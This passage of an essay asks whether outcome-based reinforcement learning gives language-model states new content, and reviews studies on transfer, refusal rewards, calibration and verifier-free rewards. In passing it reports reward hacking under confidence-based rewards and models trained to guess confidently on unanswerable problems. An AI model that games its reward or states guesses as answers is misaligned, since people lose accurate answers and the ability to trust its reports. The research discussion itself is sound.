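Agents might gain more from outcome training than models that only answer questions, because an agent can use what it finds in one step to decide on the next. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B to use a search tool. Some questions, such as the nationality of a film's director, required a second search that depended on the result of the first.

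With 64 attempts at each of 100 questions where one search depended on the other, the trained agent solved five that the starting model couldn't and failed one that the starting model could solve. It also gained five and lost one on questions where the two searches were independent. Training on expert examples of the same problems reduced the number of dependent-search questions the model could solve from 77 to 73. Zhai and colleagues take these results as evidence that reinforcement learning extends what an agent can do.

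However, only six questions changed, with five gains and one loss. If each had been equally likely to change in either direction, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time. Zhai and colleagues also found that the improvement came from shifting the agent towards strategies the starting model already had, and especially from better use of the search results. The agent may therefore have used existing strategies to solve new questions.

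Model size may matter too. *LUMOS* (2026) reports that models with 7 billion weights solved 74% of a set of unseen school mathematics problems after outcome training, against 18% after training on examples. The gap was much smaller at 32 billion weights, and the paper suggests that outcome training builds real reasoning ability in small models but mainly makes larger ones more efficient at finding solutions. This is plausible, but a smaller lead over another training method doesn't show which states either method created. The strongest commercial models are also much larger than these, and outside researchers usually can't sample the base models they came from.

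### Old feathers and new functions

Even if outcome training never creates a new state, the old states could acquire new content. Some dinosaurs that couldn't fly had feathers, probably for warmth or display. Natural selection later kept feathers in birds partly because they helped birds fly, so flight became one of their functions. On Shea's theory, a state left over from text prediction might acquire new content in a similar way, if training kept the state because it led to correct answers.

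But feathers need natural selection to preserve them. If birds with defective feathers did just as well as other birds, mutations would gradually spoil the feathers. Most weights in a network, by contrast, don't deteriorate if training leaves them alone. In one run that Mukherjee and colleagues examined, training never updated about 72% of the weights. Those weights stayed the same because nothing changed them, not because training kept them for their results.

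Training preserves or strengthens a state's influence on the answer. That influence would grow if the state usually led to right answers and shrink if it usually led to wrong ones. If Venhoff and colleagues are right, the rewards mainly teach the model when to use each mechanism. Under Shea's theory, whatever triggers a check partway through a calculation could then gain new content, perhaps that a check is needed here, while the states that carry out the check keep the content they had.

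A person can also use an old memory for a new purpose without changing what it is about. Suppose someone remembers a friend's phone number and starts using it as their computer password. They now recall it every day because it logs them in. If the friend changes numbers, the person will be wrong about the friend's number, even though the password still works. Similarly, a state that represents which words usually occur together might still be about words, even if outcome training made the model rely on it to name capitals.

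Yet the person does have a new belief, that these digits are the password, and this belief uses the digits they already remembered. A model's old state might likewise gain a second role with its own truth condition, so reusing a state could add new content without replacing the old.

Success semantics, by contrast, doesn't depend on how a state arose. Making an action more probable doesn't change what would make it succeed. If a state led a base model to answer "Warsaw" in 2% of attempts and leads the trained model to do so in 90%, the answer has the same success condition for both models, provided the goal is the same.

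Training might change the goal, though. A base model's goal, if it has one, may be to continue the text, while the trained model's goal may be to answer correctly. The same state and the same answer would then have a new success condition. Training might also connect the state to new actions. For example, if the state now led an agent to send letters to the Polish parliament, that would help rule out the interpretation that the state is about what people write.

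Neither change requires a new state or a higher pass@k. Conversely, a model could solve many more problems by combining old states whose contents stayed the same. So resolving the dispute over new abilities wouldn't by itself show where the content comes from.

### Experiments that could separate them

A better test would use questions where the text and the facts differ. Researchers could take a base model with a state that helps it name capitals and train three copies on the same countries. They would reward the first copy for naming the actual capital, the second for naming the city that people mention most often with the country, and the third at random. They would then examine the state using countries left out of the training, including some, like Australia, whose capital isn't their best-known city.

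| What the researchers find | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| The state responds as it did in the base model, and only its influence on answers differs between copies | Training reused the state, which probably kept its old content |
| The state now follows actual capitals in the first copy and well-known cities in the second | The rewards reshaped the state and gave it new content |
| The state responds as before, but in the first copy it also guides new kinds of action | Success semantics may give it a more definite content, although the state itself is old |

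For the second result, the researchers would have to check that the model uses the state. They would also need to rule out that the base model already had two states, one for capitals and one for well-known cities, and that each reward simply favoured one of them. Looking for both states in the base model before training would help rule this out.

Another experiment could test whether rewards maintain a state the model already had, as natural selection maintains feathers. Researchers could damage the state slightly, so that the model still got some answers right, and then continue training. If rewards for correct answers repaired the state and random rewards didn't, the state's survival would depend on its results, at least when it was damaged.

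## Whether content fixed by checked tasks extends to unchecked claims

A program can check a sum, a sorting function or the name of a capital, but it can't check whether Carthage had more people than Rome in 300 BC, whether a customer is disappointed, or whether a tax is unjust. People ask models about such things every day. If outcome rewards do give some of a model's states definite truth conditions, would that help fix the content of claims that no verifier scores?

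### Thoughts made of reusable parts

A carpenter who learned "longer than" by measuring planks can understand "the Danube is longer than the Rhine" without having measured a river. The thought is new, but it has a familiar part that means what it meant before. The same could be true of a language model if three premises hold:

1. The model's thoughts consist of parts that it can use again in other thoughts.
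2. Rewards for checked tasks fix what some of these parts refer to.
3. A part keeps its reference in thoughts that nobody checks.

Blackburn's version of success semantics suits this argument because it starts with the parts of thoughts. An unchecked claim would then get at least some of its content from checked tasks whenever it shared a part with the thoughts used in those tasks.

"Larger than" is a promising case. Coding tasks often check it, since a function that sorts numbers in increasing order fails its tests if it puts 10 before 9. The same phrase appears in geographical claims such as "Lake Superior is larger than Lake Baikal".

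The shared words don't establish premise 1. A model might compare numbers with one mechanism and answer questions about lakes by recalling sentences about lakes. Researchers could test this by altering the state the model uses to compare numbers so that its functions sort in the wrong order, then checking whether its answers about lakes also reverse.

Premise 2 looks safe for numbers, but code has more than one ordering. In Python, `10 > 9` is true but `"10" > "9"` is false, because the quotation marks make the values text, which Python compares character by character. If one state handles both cases, it must refer to something general, such as coming later in whichever ordering applies. This generality helps the argument, because lakes can also be ordered in more than one way. Lake Superior is larger than Lake Baikal by area but smaller by volume, so a thought about which lake is larger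 needs a general comparison plus another part that specifies the measure.

Premise 3 then seems reasonable, because the state plays the same role in the function and in the sentence. But another part of the sentence, "Lake Baikal", may refer to the lake only because of how the people who wrote the training text used the name. The claim about Carthage is similarly mixed. Programs that handle dates and quantities give a model plenty of checked practice with "before" and "more than", but probably none with Carthage. If an excavation changed historians' minds about the city's size, the new finding could reach a finished model only through what Reynolds calls live correction.

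### A tax that is unjust

The decisive part of "the tax is unjust" is the word "unjust". Premise 1 may well hold for that word, since a model can also call a verdict or a war unjust, but premise 2 is a problem.

Words like "unjust" and "justice" do appear in tasks with verifiers. In a logic puzzle, a city might have repealed every unjust tax but not its tax on windows, and the question might be whether the window tax is unjust. The verifier rewards "no". It would also reward "no" if "purple" replaced "unjust" throughout the puzzle, so the reward doesn't depend on what injustice is. An exam question about John Stuart Mill's view of justice also has a right answer, but that answer depends on what Mill wrote.

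A defender could try to define "unjust" in terms that occur in checked tasks. For example, an unjust tax might be one that takes a larger share of a poor person's income than of a rich person's, which a program could check from tax records. But someone can agree that a tax does this and still deny that it is unjust. Whether the definition is correct is another ethical question that no verifier scores.

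Success semantics doesn't easily supply the missing content either. Someone who believes that a tax is unjust and wants to oppose injustice might join a protest against it. Joining satisfies that desire only if the tax is unjust. But this account of the belief's content relies on a desire that is already about injustice, and it's hard to see what could give that desire its content, as food does for hunger.

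When a model writes "the tax is unjust", the sentence may still mean what it means when a person writes it, because words can inherit meaning from past use. Philosophers disagree about whether "unjust" refers to any property, even when a person uses it. Whether or not it does, outcome rewards seem to add nothing to its meaning.

Claims about other minds fall in between. An agent trained to haggle, with the final price as its reward, might develop a state that tracks when a buyer is annoyed. If buyers always walked away when annoyed, and only then, the rewards would fit "the buyer is annoyed" and "the buyer is about to leave" equally well. The agent's successes could separate the two only if some buyers stayed while annoyed or left for other reasons.

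### Reference, accuracy and restraint

Training on checked tasks could affect a claim like the one about Carthage in several ways. It could help fix the claim's reference, so that the claim is about the populations of those two cities. It could improve accuracy, so that claims of this kind are right more often. Or it could improve restraint, the tendency to say only what the evidence supports. If the ancient sources gave too little evidence, a model with restraint would say that it didn't know.

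Referring to something, being right about it and not overstating the evidence are different things, and a speaker can do one without another. Someone who wrongly thinks that Einstein invented the atomic bomb still refers to him. A student who guesses at every exam question may get more right answers than one who leaves some blank, but guessing overstates what the student knows. A program that replied "I don't know" to every question about Carthage would never overstate its evidence, but its replies would give no reason to think it was referring to the city.

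The experiments below measure accuracy or restraint. None measures reference directly.

### From mathematics to other subjects

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open-weight reasoning models and found that most of those that did well in mathematics did not transfer their gains to other subjects. The training method seemed to make the biggest difference. To test this, the researchers trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems. They trained one to imitate a stronger model's solutions that reached the correct answer, and the other through GRPO with a reward for correct answers.

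| Average score | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| After imitating solutions | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| After outcome rewards | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

The paper reports an average of 60.0 for the trained model on other reasoning, but the four scores used for that average, from tests of science, programming, planning and medicine, average 51.0. On the programming test, outcome training raised the score from 29.7 to 40.6, while imitation lowered it to 21.9. The "other tasks" included following instructions and answering questions in conversation.

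So accuracy can carry over to subjects that training never rewarded. But some of the gain may come from learning to answer questions at all. The base model scored only 10.0 on the conversation test, which may reflect its tendency to continue text more than what it knew.

Huan and colleagues also compared the models' internal activity before and after training, along its two main directions of variation. On mathematics problems, the average activity moved by 8.5 units after outcome training and 19.2 after imitation. On the "other tasks", it moved by nearly equal amounts, 36.9 and 38.2. This mildly supports the idea that outcome training leaves a model's existing parts in place, but an average over a whole network can stay the same even if one state's role changes.

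Bhaskar and colleagues are more pessimistic about work without fixed answers. They found that reasoning models trained mainly on mathematics did worse than ordinary instruction-trained models on a benchmark of real user requests. Their own models, trained on such requests, beat the mathematics models by 10 to 25 points on average at chat and creative writing. But the reward in that training came from a model of human preferences, so the gain doesn't show that the benefits of training on checked results extend to these tasks.

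Experiments of this kind also cannot measure accuracy on claims that have no accepted answers. Every test that Huan and colleagues used has an answer key or some other means of scoring. The questions were unchecked during training, but someone could check the answers afterwards.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

Ordinary outcome rewards encourage a model to guess. An answer with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing.

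Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) studied how outcome training affects responses to questions that have no answer in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. One of their examples began as a solvable problem. Someone writes the whole numbers from 1 up to some number on a blackboard and erases one, and the task is to find the erased number given that the rest average 35 7/17. The altered version omits that the numbers start at 1, so it has many solutions. A model with standard outcome training assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

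The researchers trained four small models on about 40,000 competition problems, and all four became less likely to refuse unanswerable questions. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, went from refusing 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems to refusing 8%. The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned a reward. With this training, the same model refused 85% of the word problems. It also refused 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, up from 9% with standard training. Its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 90% to 85%.

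The 99% score could mean that restraint carried over from mathematics to facts, but a model that answered "I don't know" to nearly every question outside mathematics would score the same. The tests with answerable questions were all entirely or largely mathematical. Adding some ordinary factual questions would have shown which explanation was right.

The reward is also narrower than restraint. Let u be the chance that a problem is unanswerable, and p the chance that the model gets it right if it isn't. Then

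average reward for answering = (1 − u) × p

average reward for refusing = u

If p is 0.7, refusing earns more once u is above about 0.41. But if a question clearly has an answer, u is 0, and guessing still earns at least as much as admitting ignorance. For example, Carthage had a definite population in 300 BC, even if nobody can now find out what it was. This reward favours recognising that a question has no answer, which is different from recognising that an answer exists but the evidence for it is missing.

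### When a model's answers agree

A model can also signal doubt by giving different answers on different attempts. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, turn this into a measure of confidence. They sample several answers to a question, group those with the same meaning, and calculate

confidence = exp(−H), where H = −Σ P(group) × log P(group)

If all eight answers agree, H is 0 and confidence is 1. If they split four and four, H is log 2 and confidence is 0.5. A model is well calibrated if its accuracy matches its confidence at every level, so that it is right about half the time when its confidence is 0.5. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

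The researchers trained models on 10,000 questions from HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, then tested them on that set and three others. These are the results for a Llama model, with the other three sets averaged together:

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Calibration error, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 49.2% | 0.295 | 0.132 |
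| Reward for correct answers | 30.8% | 49.6% | 0.257 | 0.162 |
| The same, plus a reward for agreement | 27.0% | 48.4% | 0.098 | 0.111 |

Rewarding correct answers improved accuracy on HotpotQA by 12 points but barely changed it on the three other datasets. Calibration improved slightly on HotpotQA and got worse on the other three. The decline in calibration was much smaller for a Mistral model and absent for a Qwen model, so it may not be general.

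The agreement reward gives a correct answer more credit if the other attempts agree with it, and a wrong answer more credit if they don't, so wrong answers tend to differ from one another. The improvement in calibration carried over to the other sets, where the Qwen model's calibration error fell by more than half, from 0.244 to 0.109.

The model still gives an answer every time, so this isn't quite restraint either. The doubt shows up only if someone compares several sampled answers. Computing the reward also requires a reference answer to determine which attempts should agree. If eight attempts all called a tax unjust, the formula would give a confidence of 1, but there would be no answer key for checking whether agreement on such questions goes with being right. The model might be repeating a common opinion.

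### Replacing the verifier with the model's own probabilities

Several methods try to extend outcome training to subjects where writing a verifier is difficult. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, have the model write its reasoning, then insert the reference answer and calculate how probable the model finds it:

reward = P(reference answer | question, reasoning)

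Suppose the model is asked for the capital of Australia and, after some reasoning, gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.6. A verifier that accepted only that string would give a reward of 1 for 60% of sampled answers, so the average reward would be 0.6. The method skips the sampling and uses 0.6 directly as the reward.

Training on about 61,000 questions from many subjects raised Qwen3-8B-Base's score on a broad multiple-choice exam from 59.8% to 67.2%, slightly above the 65.9% from a similar run with a verifier. The model's scores rose from 47.2% to 54.6% in history, from 31.4% to 37.3% in law and from 48.7% to 54.9% in philosophy. These gains are on exam questions with a recorded answer, which are quite different from questions such as whether a particular law is unjust.

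The method needs reference answers but no verifier, as does *RLPR*, by Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025). *RLPR* averages the probabilities of the reference answer's tokens and subtracts what that average would have been without the reasoning. Training a Qwen model on 77,000 prompts outside mathematics raised its average on four general benchmarks from 44.9 to 56.1, and its score on MATH-500 from 63.0 to 78.0. Gains in accuracy can evidently carry over from other subjects to mathematics, as well as from mathematics to other subjects.

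Long answers are harder to learn when the reward is the answer's probability. If a model gives each token of a 200-token answer a probability of 0.9, the probability of the whole answer is 0.9²⁰⁰, less than one in a billion, so the reward is practically zero. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, found that learning stalled in such cases. Using the logarithm of the probability as the reward fixed this. The logarithm in this example is about −21, and it still changes measurably when the model improves slightly.

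But text prediction also maximises this log-probability. On long proofs and general instructions, where no verifier was available, the log-probability reward did about as well as ordinary training on the written answers. The model's reasoning also shrank to almost nothing and stayed that way, so the method became largely the same as that ordinary training. Where no verifier exists, then, this method mostly fails to separate reinforcing correct results from reinforcing likely text.

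Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, reward open-ended writing for containing keywords from reference responses in the right order, and for features of style such as length and formatting. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote the reference responses. Training with this reward raised a Qwen model's average score on five benchmarks of open-ended tasks from 11.6 to 39.8. Training it to imitate responses to the same number of prompts raised the average to 36.3. With a reward like this, "unjust" could become the decisive part of a checked task. If the reference response called the tax unjust, the model could earn more by using the word. But the program would be checking for the word, so it would give the same reward whether or not the tax was unjust.

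Other methods use no reference answer and reward a model for being confident or consistent. Kwiatkowski and colleagues summarise research showing that such rewards can only sharpen what the base model already covers, and that they tend to lead to reward hacking or a loss of variety. On a disputed ethical question, they would probably make the model give its most common answer more often.

### Work that people have to grade

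Many tasks have no automatic verifier but do have standards that experts can apply. The research group Epoch AI has been testing models on its own staff's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, argue that benchmarks can mislead because they often include only tasks that are easy to grade and developers sometimes train models to do well on them. In the October round, six models attempted 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average.

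In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models all fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees. These included the two models with the highest scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see "a growing chasm" between how well AI does on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Their first evaluations tested whether agents can do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. Models proved the local smoothing conjecture in the same year.

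The lack of outcome rewards for open-ended work may explain part of the gap. But Epoch's tasks also require a model to gather context and use several tools, so they differ from typical benchmark questions in more than grading. A fairer comparison would use equally long tasks, some with a verifier and some without.

The gap also concerns the quality of the work, which doesn't settle what the work is about. A bad research paper about tides is still about tides, and its mistakes are mistakes only because it is about tides. If next year's models met Epoch's standard on every task, that would show they could satisfy expert readers, but their claims about unjust taxes might still get all of their content from the people who wrote the training text.
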